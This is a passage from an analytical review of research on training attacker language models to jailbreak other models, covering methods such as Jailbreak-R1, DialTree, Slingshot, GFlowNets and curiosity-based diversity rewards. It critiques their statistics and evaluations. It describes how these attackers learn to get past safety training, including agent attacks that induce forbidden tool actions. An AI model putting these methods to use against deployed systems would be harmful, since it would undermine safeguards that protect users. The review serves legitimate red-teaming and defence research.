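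Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which leaves imitation out, needed fewer attempts per success than the full version (1.72 against 2.05, in the last column), but it may not have been quicker on the same goals. If the averages cover only the goals that each attacker eventually broke, they cover different goals. Out of every 100 goals, Jailbreak-R1-Zero broke about 56, which took some 96 attempts, and the full version broke about 65, which took some 134. That is 38 more attempts for nine more goals, or about four for each additional goal. The full version could therefore have been just as quick on the goals that both attackers broke, and have a worse average only because it also broke harder ones.

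Another explanation is that Jailbreak-R1-Zero really was quicker because it had settled on a few reliable attacks, which would fit with its lower diversity. Comparing the two attackers on the goals that both broke would show which explanation is right.

Guo and colleagues report that their method is 28% more efficient on average. But based on the averages in their table, the full version needed only about 20% fewer attempts than the mean of the six other methods, while Jailbreak-R1-Zero needed about 33% fewer.

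When each method had up to 20 attempts per goal, Jailbreak-R1 kept succeeding on new goals with more attempts, while the other methods did poorly in later rounds. The paper attributes this to Jailbreak-R1's more varied attacks, which scored on average 40% higher on diversity than those of other methods. This is some evidence that diversity helps coverage, because the later attempts reached goals that the earlier ones had missed. Some of the later successes may be luck, since the targets' replies were partly random and the same attack can fail once and then work, but every method benefited from that luck.

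### What changed at each stage

Guo and colleagues also measured the attacker after each stage. Imitation substantially raised both success and diversity. Exploration reduced the number of attempts per success but hardly changed the success rate. In general, success rose and diversity fell over the course of training.

This stage was meant to produce variety but mostly improved efficiency. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the other half of the reward, which taught the attacker to stay on goal. To see how this could work, suppose an attacker loses the goal in 30% of its attempts and succeeds in half of the rest. It succeeds in 35% of attempts overall and needs 2.9 attempts per success on average. If it stops losing the goal, it needs only 2. But within ten attempts it would break about 99% of such goals in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so the share of goals it breaks barely changes.

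If this explanation is right, the on-goal classifier contributed more than the diversity reward did, but Guo and colleagues didn't test the two separately. They did train a version that skipped exploration and went straight from imitation to attack, and it was only slightly less diverse than the full one. That small loss is hard to interpret because the attack stage also rewards diversity, so skipping exploration only shortened the time the attacker was rewarded for it. The experiment can't show how much exploration would help an attacker whose final stage rewards success alone.

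Diversity declined overall even though both reinforcement-learning stages rewarded it. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) group Jailbreak-R1 with methods that maximize reward and argue that such methods are prone to collapsing onto a few attacks. Here the diversity reward seems to have limited the decline without preventing it, since the finished attacker was still more varied than the methods it was compared with.

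In the ablation, skipping imitation lowered the final success rate by 10.1% and diversity by 10.7%. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge of attacks tends to settle on a local optimum, a set of attacks that works better than any small change to it but isn't the best available. This is plausible because training can reinforce only attacks the model happens to generate, and the imitation examples contain approaches it might never have generated by chance.

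The paper isn't entirely clear about what Jailbreak-R1-Zero left out. According to the main text, it skipped the imitation stage but went through exploration and attack. An appendix says it omitted a "preheating step", which sounds more like the exploration stage, since the paper calls that stage "warm-up". The main text is more explicit and is probably right, but if the appendix meant exploration, the comparison would mix the effects of two stages.

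To test whether the weakened targets helped, Guo and colleagues took the attacker from the end of exploration and trained it directly against the original model. Its reward didn't rise steadily the way it did with the three weakened copies.

The two reward curves come from different targets, which limits how well they can be compared. Attacks succeed more often against a weakened model, so even an attacker that learned nothing would get a higher reward against it. But each switch to a less weakened copy should lower the reward unless the attacker has improved, so a steady rise through the switches suggests real learning. Developers need to know how often each attacker succeeds against the original model at the end of training, and the ablation results don't include that.

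### One run of each version

The claim that imitation helps depends on the difference between two trained models. Guo and colleagues report one average for each model, without error bars or repeated training runs.

The choice of test goals probably doesn't explain the difference. HarmBench has 200 standard requests, and the steps between the paper's scores suggest the test used a set of that size. If all 1,600 results across eight targets were independent, the standard error of the 9.3-point difference would be about 1.7 points. If the results for each goal were the same on every target, the standard error would be about 4.9 points. The true figure should lie between these, so the difference is two to five times its standard error.

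Using more test goals wouldn't reduce the variation between training runs. The same recipe can produce a better or worse attacker depending on which attacks the model happens to try early in training. Diversity rewards can add to this variation, as they did in the collapsed runs of *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Training each version of Jailbreak-R1 several times would show whether the 9.3 points are typical.

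The two versions also differ in more than the order of training. The full version had 2,000 examples that Jailbreak-R1-Zero never saw, and it went through an additional stage. The paper mentions no extra reinforcement learning for Jailbreak-R1-Zero to make up for this. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra information or training, and an attacker given the same examples another way, such as in its prompt, might have done as well.

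Vicuna-7B was an exception to the overall result. Jailbreak-R1-Zero did better against it by about two points, or roughly four goals out of 200. This may be noise, since the standard error of such a difference on 200 goals could easily be three to five points. If the difference is real, it would fit the idea that imitation helps most when early successes are rare. Vicuna is a 2023 model with weak safety training, so an attacker can find successes by chance and may need examples less.

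Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates, even with error bars, are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and do so accurately. The two versions of Jailbreak-R1 meet the first condition reasonably well, because they faced the same goals and targets. The comparison with outside methods is less secure. For example, PAIR and TAP revise their attacks in response to the target's replies, while Jailbreak-R1 is trained beforehand and then makes separate attempts.

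Training goals may also have overlapped with test goals. Guo and colleagues collected 7,000 attack goals from public sources, including 397 from HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's 510 requests for development and forbid tuning on the other 410, which form the test set, so at least 297 of the 397 must be test requests. If those were among the training goals, the scores overstate how well the attacker handles new goals. This would affect both versions of Jailbreak-R1, so it would cast more doubt on their lead over the other methods than on the gap between the two versions.

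Some of the successes are doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the goal concerned biological weapons. The target condemned the request, then offered a hypothetical lesson with harmless substitutes, and the judge scored this as a success. In another, the goal was a program to steal passwords, but the attack asked only for a program to find them and for advice on preventing misuse. The judge scored that as a success too. *JailMeter* (2026), a method for judging jailbreaks, counts a reply as a success only if it gives concrete and complete content that serves the original request. A judge that strict might well have rejected both replies.

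### Old targets and untested defenses

The eight targets are old, and several are no longer available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists October 28, 2025 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than five months after the paper appeared. Google's *model versions* lists June 1, 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI will shut down the last versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027.

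This limits what the results show about imitation and weakened targets, as well as the headline success rate. When *JailMeter* re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, success generally fell as the models became newer. None of the eight targets is as hard to break as GPT-5.6-Terra, so both techniques had less to contribute in Guo and colleagues' tests. Their results don't show whether attacks learned on a weakened copy would carry over to a model with much stronger defenses.

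Even among the older models, attacks didn't carry over evenly. Guo and colleagues trained the finished attacker further against Llama 2. Its success rate rose by 3.8% on Llama 2 and also rose on Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but it fell by 4.3% on Llama 3. They take this as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. The changes are small, around eight goals each if the test had 200, so they don't firmly establish the pattern.

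Guo and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. The attacker sends a single message and can't adjust to the target's reply. Training is slow and takes a lot of compute, because each reward in the attack stage depends on the outputs of the target, the on-goal classifier and the judge. And safety classifiers can easily detect the attacks, which rely on the meaning of ordinary language. A company that screens prompts with such a classifier could block many of the attacks before its model replied, so the success rates may overstate the danger to a complete product.

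## Imitation before or after exploration

Jailbreak-R1 did better with a supervised warm-up than without one, but the comparison used only one training run of each version. Several other researchers also start with imitation, one pair skipped it, and one group had the attacker explore first, then trained a fresh copy to imitate the best of what it found.

### What a warm-up teaches

Demonstrations show an attacker model kinds of attack that it might never write by chance. They also get the model to write attacks at all, since most attackers begin as chat models trained to refuse harmful work. Both effects should produce early successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

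A warmed-up attacker may, however, keep searching near the old attacks. Suppose an untrained model would write some unfamiliar kind of attack once in a thousand attempts, and a warm-up reduces this to once in a million by making the demonstrated kinds much more probable. At 1,536 attacks per iteration, the number in Tava's runs, the untrained model would try the unfamiliar kind once or twice per iteration, while the warmed-up attacker would take about 650 iterations to try it once. The KL penalty can make this worse when the warmed-up attacker is the reference model.

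*SEMA* (2026), a method for attacks that run over several messages, first trains the attacker on its own attacks. This is meant to stop the attacker from refusing and make its format consistent, so that reinforcement learning wastes fewer attempts. The attacker has no outside examples to stay close to, but this warm-up also can't teach it anything it didn't already know. A successor, *SEMA-Auto* (2026), uses several synthetic conversations for each goal.

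### Learning conversations from examples

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker for conversations of up to five messages. They started with 400 synthetic conversations in which the attacker writes out its thinking before each message. They trained attackers on all 400, or on the 200, 100 or 50 that were least alike, and then gave each attacker one round of training against the target. The attacker that began with 100 had the best combination of harmful replies and diversity. The differences were small, with all the diversity scores between 0.65 and 0.70, but they give no reason to think that adding similar demonstrations helps.

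The written thinking seemed to help. When Guo, Li and colleagues removed it from the demonstrations and retrained the attacker, it drew replies that were much less harmful.

After the warm-up came three rounds in which the attacker and the target both trained. The attacker's part used direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. From a given point in a conversation, the attacker tried alternative messages, and each version of the conversation continued to its end. A reward for harmfulness and diversity then determined which message had led to the better result. The loss for one pair is:

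$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^{+}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{+}\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^{-}\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{-}\mid s)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ is the better message, $y^{-}$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the new attacker favors the better message over the worse one more strongly than the old attacker did. The old attacker comes from the previous round, so the formula ties each round directly to the one before it and only indirectly to the demonstrations.

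On 200 requests from AdvBench, the attacker's average success rate against six models was 58.1% after the first round, 61.1% after the second and 63.9% after the third. The best other method reached 53.4%. Between the first and third rounds, the attacker's success rate rose 13 points against Vicuna-7B but only 1.5 points, or three requests out of 200, against each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The published success rates begin after the first round, so they don't show how much of the 58.1% came from imitation.

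Some of the attacker's variety came from the starting model rather than from either training stage. After one round of training, an attacker built on Qwen2.5-7B drew replies about as harmful as one built on Zephyr-7B did, but its attacks were more diverse. Its opening messages had a diversity score of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the Zephyr-7B attacker.

Guo, Li and colleagues accept the main objection to imitating first, which is that the attacks can't go beyond the coverage and quality of the initial data. They offer no experiment to support this claim and leave the problem to future work. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. They warmed up an attacker called DialTree on 397 conversations and found that reinforcement learning then led it to strategies absent from its training data.

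DialTree explores more systematically than MTSA does. At each point in a conversation, it writes four alternative messages, discards any that are malformed or off topic, and continues from some of the rest. The trainer can therefore compare different choices made in the same situation. Although DialTree trained against only one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, it succeeded against 12 other models 81.5% of the time.

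In the same test, MTSA averaged about 32% and Jailbreak-R1 about 15%. All three attackers started with imitation, so having a warm-up can't explain the differences in their scores, although the quality of the demonstrations might. Jailbreak-R1 scored far below the 65% reported in its own paper, which tested mostly older models and allowed more than one attempt per goal. Jailbreak-R1 also sends a single message, while DialTree can adapt its messages to the target's replies.

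An attacker can lose what it learned in the warm-up during reinforcement learning. DialTree learned from its demonstrations to write its thinking first and then its message, with markers labeling each part, and after the warm-up it almost never made a formatting mistake. During reinforcement learning, the share of malformed outputs rose to over 70%. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues think the cause was the many early failures, about 60% of conversations. GRPO's update penalizes the markers in a failed attack along with the bad idea, so they exempted the markers from negative updates. A kind of attack that fails early but would work once refined could disappear in the same way, and exempting the markers wouldn't prevent that. *SEMA-Auto* adds a supervised loss on the attacker's decision at each turn during reinforcement learning, which should protect at least that part of what it has learned.

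### An attacker without demonstrations

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) skipped the warm-up because they had no suitable data for the kind of attack they were studying. Their attacker, Slingshot, has no tools of its own. It sends messages to an AI agent that controls tools such as email and banking software, and tries to get the agent to do something it would normally refuse to do. A program checks whether the agent carried out the forbidden action, so the main reward doesn't depend on a judge model.

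The test used 41 tasks that Slingshot hadn't trained on, with 100 attempts at each. With the same instructions, the model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts before training and 67.0% after, and its ASR@10 rose from 15.0% to 80.4%. All the tasks came from a pool of 575 variations on a set of hand-written scenarios, so some test tasks may have closely resembled training tasks.

However, Slingshot's attacker could earn some reward from the start. Nellessen and Kachman chose 70 training tasks on which the untrained attacker already succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. By the formula for informative groups, a group of 16 attempts at such a task has a 63% to 97% chance of containing both successes and failures. At the untrained attacker's 1.7% success rate on the test tasks, the chance would have been 24%.

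The attacker had other help that partly substituted for a warm-up. Its instructions gave it a role and general advice on strategy. Half of its training attempts were against a version of the target with less strict security instructions. A judge model also gave partial credit for a coherent strategy, whether or not the attack worked. An attacker trained without partial credit had a success rate of 58.5%, compared with 67.0% for the main attacker, but it could send only one message per attempt, while the main attacker trained with up to three. In a separate comparison, success during training peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with three, so the message limit could account for about half of the 8.5-point gap.

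Slingshot therefore shows that an attacker can do without demonstrations when it already succeeds occasionally, but not what would happen against a target that blocks every early attempt.

Like Tava's attacker, Slingshot converged on a narrow range of attacks without examples to copy. Nellessen and Kachman had expected elaborate manipulation over several messages, but Slingshot settled on short, command-like messages of about 70 tokens, even when it had room for 1,024. Separate training runs found variants of the same approach, though nothing in the reward favored variety. An attacker first trained on persuasive conversations might have missed this approach, which is a point in favor of skipping that step.

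Relying on one approach hurt Slingshot against some other models. It succeeded 57.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, but only 1.0% against Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano and never against Claude 3 Haiku. The untrained attacker did slightly better against those last three, at 1.2% to 3.3%. Slingshot's 56.0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper's abstract highlights, is less impressive than it looks because the untrained attacker succeeded 40.7% of the time with instructions that contained no strategic advice.

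### Sampling in proportion to reward

Imitation can also come after exploration, when the attacker has found successes of its own to imitate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, explored with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a method for training a model to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward:

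$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}R(y')$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for attack $y$, and $Z$ is the total reward of all possible attacks. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three attacks existed, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. An attacker that maximizes its reward would always write the first, while one that samples in proportion to reward would write them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

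The reward combines harmfulness with fluency:

$$R(y)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log J(y,z)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\gamma}$$

$J(y,z)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the target's reply $z$ is harmful, and the average is over several replies to the same attack. The second factor is the probability that the reference model would write the attack, which is very low for garbled text. The settings $\tau$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply the reward distinguishes good attacks from slightly worse ones.

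Training minimizes a squared error called the trajectory balance loss:

$$L(y)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log R(y)\big)^2$$

$Z_\theta$ is a running estimate of $Z$, which the attacker learns along with its other parameters because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible attacks. In the example, $Z$ is 2. If the attacker writes the first attack 90% of the time, the expression in brackets is 0.59, which is above zero, so training makes the attack less probable even though it has the highest reward of the three. GRPO would make it more probable, because its reward is still above average. If the attacker writes the second attack only 5% of the time, the expression is −2.08, and training makes it more probable.

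The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller in theory. The ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective also spreads probability over many attacks, in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If $r$ is the average of $\log J$, $\beta$ equals $\tau$ and $\gamma$ is 1, as it was in these experiments, the GFlowNet has the same target distribution. Lee and colleagues note a similar equivalence with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The GFlowNet's practical advantage must then come largely from how the training proceeds.

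GRPO, as Tava used it, learned only from the latest batch, while the GFlowNet also trains on stored attacks from earlier in the run. A stored attack can therefore keep influencing the GFlowNet attacker after the attacker has stopped writing it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a simple reward-maximizing algorithm, ended up repeating a single prompt despite a KL penalty.

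### A final stage of imitation

The GFlowNet alone worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly, two models with little or no safety training, but its success rate fell sharply against safety-trained models. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes had become too rare, and they also found the results very sensitive to $\tau$. If the judge scores two equally fluent attacks at 0.9 and 0.8, then when the GFlowNet writes one of the two, it should write the better one 53% of the time if $\tau$ is 1, 76% if it is 0.1, and almost always if it is 0.01.

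They solved this by using the GFlowNet to collect attacks. They stored the attacks it generated during training and kept those that were harmful and fluent enough. Then they discarded the trained attacker, went back to a copy from before exploration and trained that copy to imitate the collection. Every attack that passes the filter counts equally at this stage, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 no longer matters. The extra stage took about two hours, under 5% of the total, while exploration took almost 42.

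The table gives attackers' success rates, averaged over five runs. The attackers were trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, then tested on it and on other models.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it (%) | Llama-2-7b (%) | Llama-3-70b (%) | Mistral-7b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
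| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

The final imitation stage raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it from 11.6% to 85.2%. REINFORCE did better on that model, but the one prompt it produced failed completely on nine of the ten other models in the full test. Imitation also made the choice of $\tau$ much less important. The attacker stayed both successful and diverse at settings from 0.01 to 1, whereas changing $\tau$ without imitation improved one and reduced the other.

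The imitation stage can only be as good as the collection of attacks it uses. The supervised attacker of Perez and colleagues, which imitated an untrained model's successes, was barely better than few-shot prompting. Lee and colleagues tested this directly against Llama-2-7b. Exploration with the GFlowNet produced 9,021 attacks that passed the filter, and the attacker trained on them succeeded 62.7% of the time. When they explored using reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus instead, no attacks passed the filter, so there was nothing to imitate. Placing imitation after exploration doesn't solve the problem of exploration starting without any reward.

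A developer can also use a stored collection to attack a new model by running the old attacks against it, keeping those that work and repeating only the imitation stage. Lee and colleagues found that this worked considerably better than using the original attacker unchanged, and it avoids another 42 hours of exploration.

The varied attacks were also more useful for defense. After the researchers trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse the full method's attacks, new attacks from the same attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time. When they trained it on any other method's attacks instead, the full method's attacks succeeded 81% to 92% of the time. The 3.8% rate is low partly because the model was tested on the kind of attack it had just been trained to refuse. The higher rates are more informative, because they mean that the other methods' attacks had missed most of these weaknesses.

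### Imitation at both ends

The method is distinctive for using imitation after exploration, but it also uses imitation before. The attacker, a small GPT-2 model, trained on 3,003 known harmful prompts before exploring. The copy used in the last stage had also been trained this way. The experiments therefore show what a second round of imitation adds to an attacker that has already had one, and they can't be used to determine whether imitation works better before or after exploration.

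The warm-up alone produced a weak attacker, which succeeded against Gemma-2b-it either 4% or 15% of the time, depending on which of two conflicting tables in the paper is correct. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, got a similar result when they repeated the method with newer models, using Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma3-4B. Imitation alone succeeded 8% of the time. Adding the GFlowNet stage and the final imitation stage raised this to 79% and made the attacks more diverse, with average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54. They added both stages together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

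They also changed the warm-up data while keeping everything else the same. The original prompts were mostly hate speech, and many were nearly identical. A version with fewer near-duplicates and some new kinds of manipulation gave better results in both English and Turkish. The choice of demonstrations therefore still affected the attacker after it had explored on its own and imitated its own discoveries. This fits the worry that attackers are limited by their first examples, and suggests that better examples are an easy way to relax those limits.

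These attackers have an easier task than Jailbreak-R1 or MTSA in one respect, because they aren't given a goal. They can ask for anything harmful, so they can drift toward requests that the target will answer. Lee and colleagues leave attacks with a specified request to future work.

### Removing the estimate of Z

Kwon and colleagues tried to fix the GFlowNet itself. They attribute much of its instability to $Z_\theta$, the estimate of the total reward. In the three-attack example, if $Z_\theta$ is 20 when the true total is 2, the error for the second attack changes from −2.08 to +0.22. Training then makes that attack even less probable, although the attacker already writes it far too rarely.

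Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares attacks in pairs:

$$L(y_1,y_2)=\big(f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big)^2,\qquad f(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log R(y)$$

$Z$ would appear in both terms, so it cancels, and the best solution stays the same. For two independent samples, the average of this loss is twice the variance of $f$, which is zero only if $f$ has the same value for every attack. The probabilities are then a constant multiple of the rewards, and the constant is $1/Z$ because the probabilities must add up to 1.

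Two filters deal with unreliable rewards. One ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may only reflect randomness in the target's replies. The other gives no reward to an attack if its least probable tokens are too improbable on average, which excludes gibberish without penalizing every unusual word.

The paper's main measure is the number of unique attacks. Each method generates 1,024 attacks, and a clustering algorithm groups the successful ones by meaning, with each group counting as one unique attack. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 93.8% of the time but produced only about 18 unique attacks, or about 53 successes per group. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 92.6% of the time and produced 134, or about seven successes per group.

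Most of the improvement came from two filters rather than from removing $Z_\theta$. In the ablations, a GFlowNet with the usual fluency term found 14 unique attacks. Replacing that term with the new gibberish filter raised the number to 67, comparing attacks in pairs, which removes $Z_\theta$, raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. $Z_\theta$ can also be removed without pairs. When Kwon and colleagues compared each attack's $f$ with the mean or the median of its batch, they got 106 and 110. They say the advantage of pairs is that they make the near-equal filter possible.

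Lee and colleagues had already found that a final imitation stage remedies the GFlowNet's sensitivity, but the Stable-GFlowNet paper reports no comparison with that version. Its baseline uses their implementation, but the description mentions only the GFlowNet objective and the store of earlier attacks. A better objective might make the final stage unnecessary, or the two might work best together. Stable-GFlowNet does keep the warm-up, as both of the other GFlowNet studies did.

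Kwon and colleagues also ran a cross-attack test. They trained copies of the target to refuse the attacks from one method, then attacked each copy with the others. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attacks from | Original target | Trained on GFlowNet attacks | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 attacks | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 0.03 |
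| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 0.75 |

The comparison between the two GFlowNets is reasonably fair, since both used the same attacker model and trained against the same target. Training a model on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks stopped nearly all of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while training on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks left more than a fifth of Stable-GFlowNet's working. This is better evidence of coverage than a diversity score, because it shows that one set of attacks exploits most of the weaknesses the other does, as well as some it misses. However, the hardened model may refuse too much. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, but that is a weak check on whether it now refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

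### The comparison with Jailbreak-R1

The results don't support ranking Jailbreak-R1 against Stable-GFlowNet. To save computation, Kwon and colleagues used the published version of Jailbreak-R1 without training it on their target model, while Stable-GFlowNet had trained against that target. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. Jailbreak-R1 had the advantage of almost five times as many parameters, but it had learned to pursue goals given to it, a skill that doesn't raise its score on this test.

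The gap was much smaller on two models that neither attacker had trained against. Stable-GFlowNet found 35 unique attacks on Gemma3-4B and Jailbreak-R1 found 31. On Llama3.2-3B the numbers were 52 and 46. Both differences are within the spread between runs. On two other models, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B, Stable-GFlowNet found more than twice as many as Jailbreak-R1.

The count of unique attacks also works differently for the two attackers. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes in 1,024 attempts, and virtually every one was unique, so its score of 75 was limited by how often it succeeded. More attempts would probably have raised it. By other measures its attacks were much more varied than Stable-GFlowNet's, with an average embedding distance of 0.80 compared with 0.48. A different clustering algorithm, which looks for dense groups, found only eight among Jailbreak-R1's successes and 81 among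 Stable-GFlowNet's, but this kind of algorithm will find few groups in any small set of attacks that are all dissimilar.

The same shortage of successes affected the cross-attack test. To train the target against Jailbreak-R1, Kwon and colleagues duplicated its few successful attacks until they had around 900. The resulting model was therefore trained on fewer than a tenth as many distinct successful attacks as the model trained against Stable-GFlowNet, and unsurprisingly, 56% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded against it. At Jailbreak-R1's success rate, collecting 900 distinct successes would have taken about 12,000 attempts. That would have been a fairer test of how useful its attacks are for training a defender, though it would also have confirmed that collecting them against this target takes many attempts.

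## Rewarding diversity during training

GFlowNets encourage variety through the training objective. Most other methods keep ordinary reinforcement learning and encourage variety in one of three ways. Some, like Jailbreak-R1, begin with a separate exploration phase that rewards varied attacks before success counts. Others keep a diversity term in the reward alongside success throughout training. A third group uses conditioning, which changes the attacker's input by giving it many different goals, or by showing it its own earlier attacks and asking for something new.

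An exploration phase ends before the success reward begins to narrow the attacker's range of attacks. A diversity term still applies during that narrowing, but it preserves only the kind of variety that its formula measures. Giving the attacker many goals helps vary what it asks for, but it may still use the same trick every time. Showing the attacker its earlier attacks gives it a record of what it has tried. Without that record, an attacker that receives the same input every time can vary its output only by chance.

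### Curiosity as a reward

An early and influential diversity term comes from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. The researchers took the usual objective, a success reward with a KL penalty, and added three terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)-\lambda_E\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda_W B_W(y)+\lambda_M B_M(y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R(z)$ is a classifier's toxicity score for the target's reply. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The bonus is zero for an attack that the attacker writes every time and $6.9\lambda_E$ for one that it writes once in a thousand tries. $B_W$ and $B_M$ reward novelty. The trainer stores every attack written so far. $B_W$ is higher when a new attack shares few word sequences with the stored ones, and $B_M$ is higher when it differs from them in meaning.

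The entropy bonus rewards randomness, so an attacker that alternates between two attacks keeps earning the same bonus indefinitely, but its novelty reward falls as the store fills with copies. Consistent with this, the ablations found that the entropy bonus alone slightly raised diversity of meaning but not of wording. Rewarding new wording raised both, and all three terms together gave the most varied attacks. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased diversity much less.

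The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. When it attacked another copy of GPT-2 that was continuing film reviews, the curiosity rewards made its attacks more varied without reducing the share that drew toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the rewards increased both variety and that share. The researchers suggest that successful attacks were harder to find in that setting, so better exploration also helped the attacker find more of them.

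These scores cover every attack written during training. An attacker that repeats one idea for a while and then switches to another can produce a varied collection even if its attacks at any one time are similar. That is fine for a developer who wants the collection, but less so for one who wants to use the finished attacker. Beutel and colleagues tested finished attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and found that those trained with curiosity rewards had an average embedding distance of only 0.08. Their success rate averaged 69%, with an error of 42 points across three training runs.

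The paper's best-known result is also its weakest. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. But the four examples in the main text are harmless questions with polite, confused answers. In one, Llama 2 responded that college football isn't a real sport, and the classifier gave the reply a 51% probability of being toxic. Another polite correction scored 94%. At least some of the 196 were therefore classifier errors that the novelty rewards had helped the attacker find.

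### Success as a minimum

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, changed both halves of the curiosity reward. They argue that a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 is hardly a better find than one with 0.83, so an attacker shouldn't give up variety to get it. Their attacker maximizes diversity, $D$, on condition that the average score, $J$, stays above a chosen minimum, $c$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[D(y)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[J(y,z)]-c\big)$$

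The weight $\lambda$ rises automatically while the attacker's average score is below the minimum, which makes success matter more, and falls once the score is above it.

This doesn't quite implement the argument, because the condition applies to the average. A score of 0.96 is still rewarded more than 0.83 whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, and the attacker can offset failures with strong successes. With the minimum average set at 0.7, 68.6% of attacks scored above 0.5, the threshold for success. If every attack had scored 0.7, all of them would have counted as successes, so the attacker seems to have mixed clear successes with clear failures. In practice, the method amounts to setting the weight on success automatically.

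Zhao and colleagues' other change is to base the novelty reward on an attack's similarity to only its 16 nearest neighbors in the store. With an average over the whole store, repetition barely lowers the reward. If the store holds 10,000 attacks and a new one has an average similarity of 0.10 to them, writing it another 100 times raises that average only to about 0.11, so the attacker still gets a high novelty reward for repeating it. With 16 neighbors, the reward falls to its minimum after 16 repetitions, because all the neighbors are then copies.

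They compared the methods at similar success rates, using a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions as the target. Each row averages three runs.

| Method | Attacks that succeed (%) | Diversity of wording | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 |
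| DiveR-CT | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 |

At least against this weak target, most of the available diversity could be gained with little loss of success. Adding curiosity rewards to the success-only attacker increased the embedding distance more than tenfold and lowered success by less than two points. Giving up another 42 points of success made the wording more varied but not the meaning.

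DiveR-CT's advantage over the curiosity method is much smaller, and the nearest-neighbor reward seems to explain much of it. When Zhao and colleagues added that reward to the curiosity method, the embedding distance rose from 0.355 to 0.387. DiveR-CT reached 0.402 at about the same success rate. The self-adjusting weight was more useful when the target changed. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity attacker's success rate dropped sharply with its usual weights, while DiveR-CT succeeded more often and produced more varied attacks.

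Requiring less success from the attacker also made it rely less on the judge's mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues re-scored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training, the success rate of the attacker trained only for success fell much further than DiveR-CT's.

### Different words, same attack

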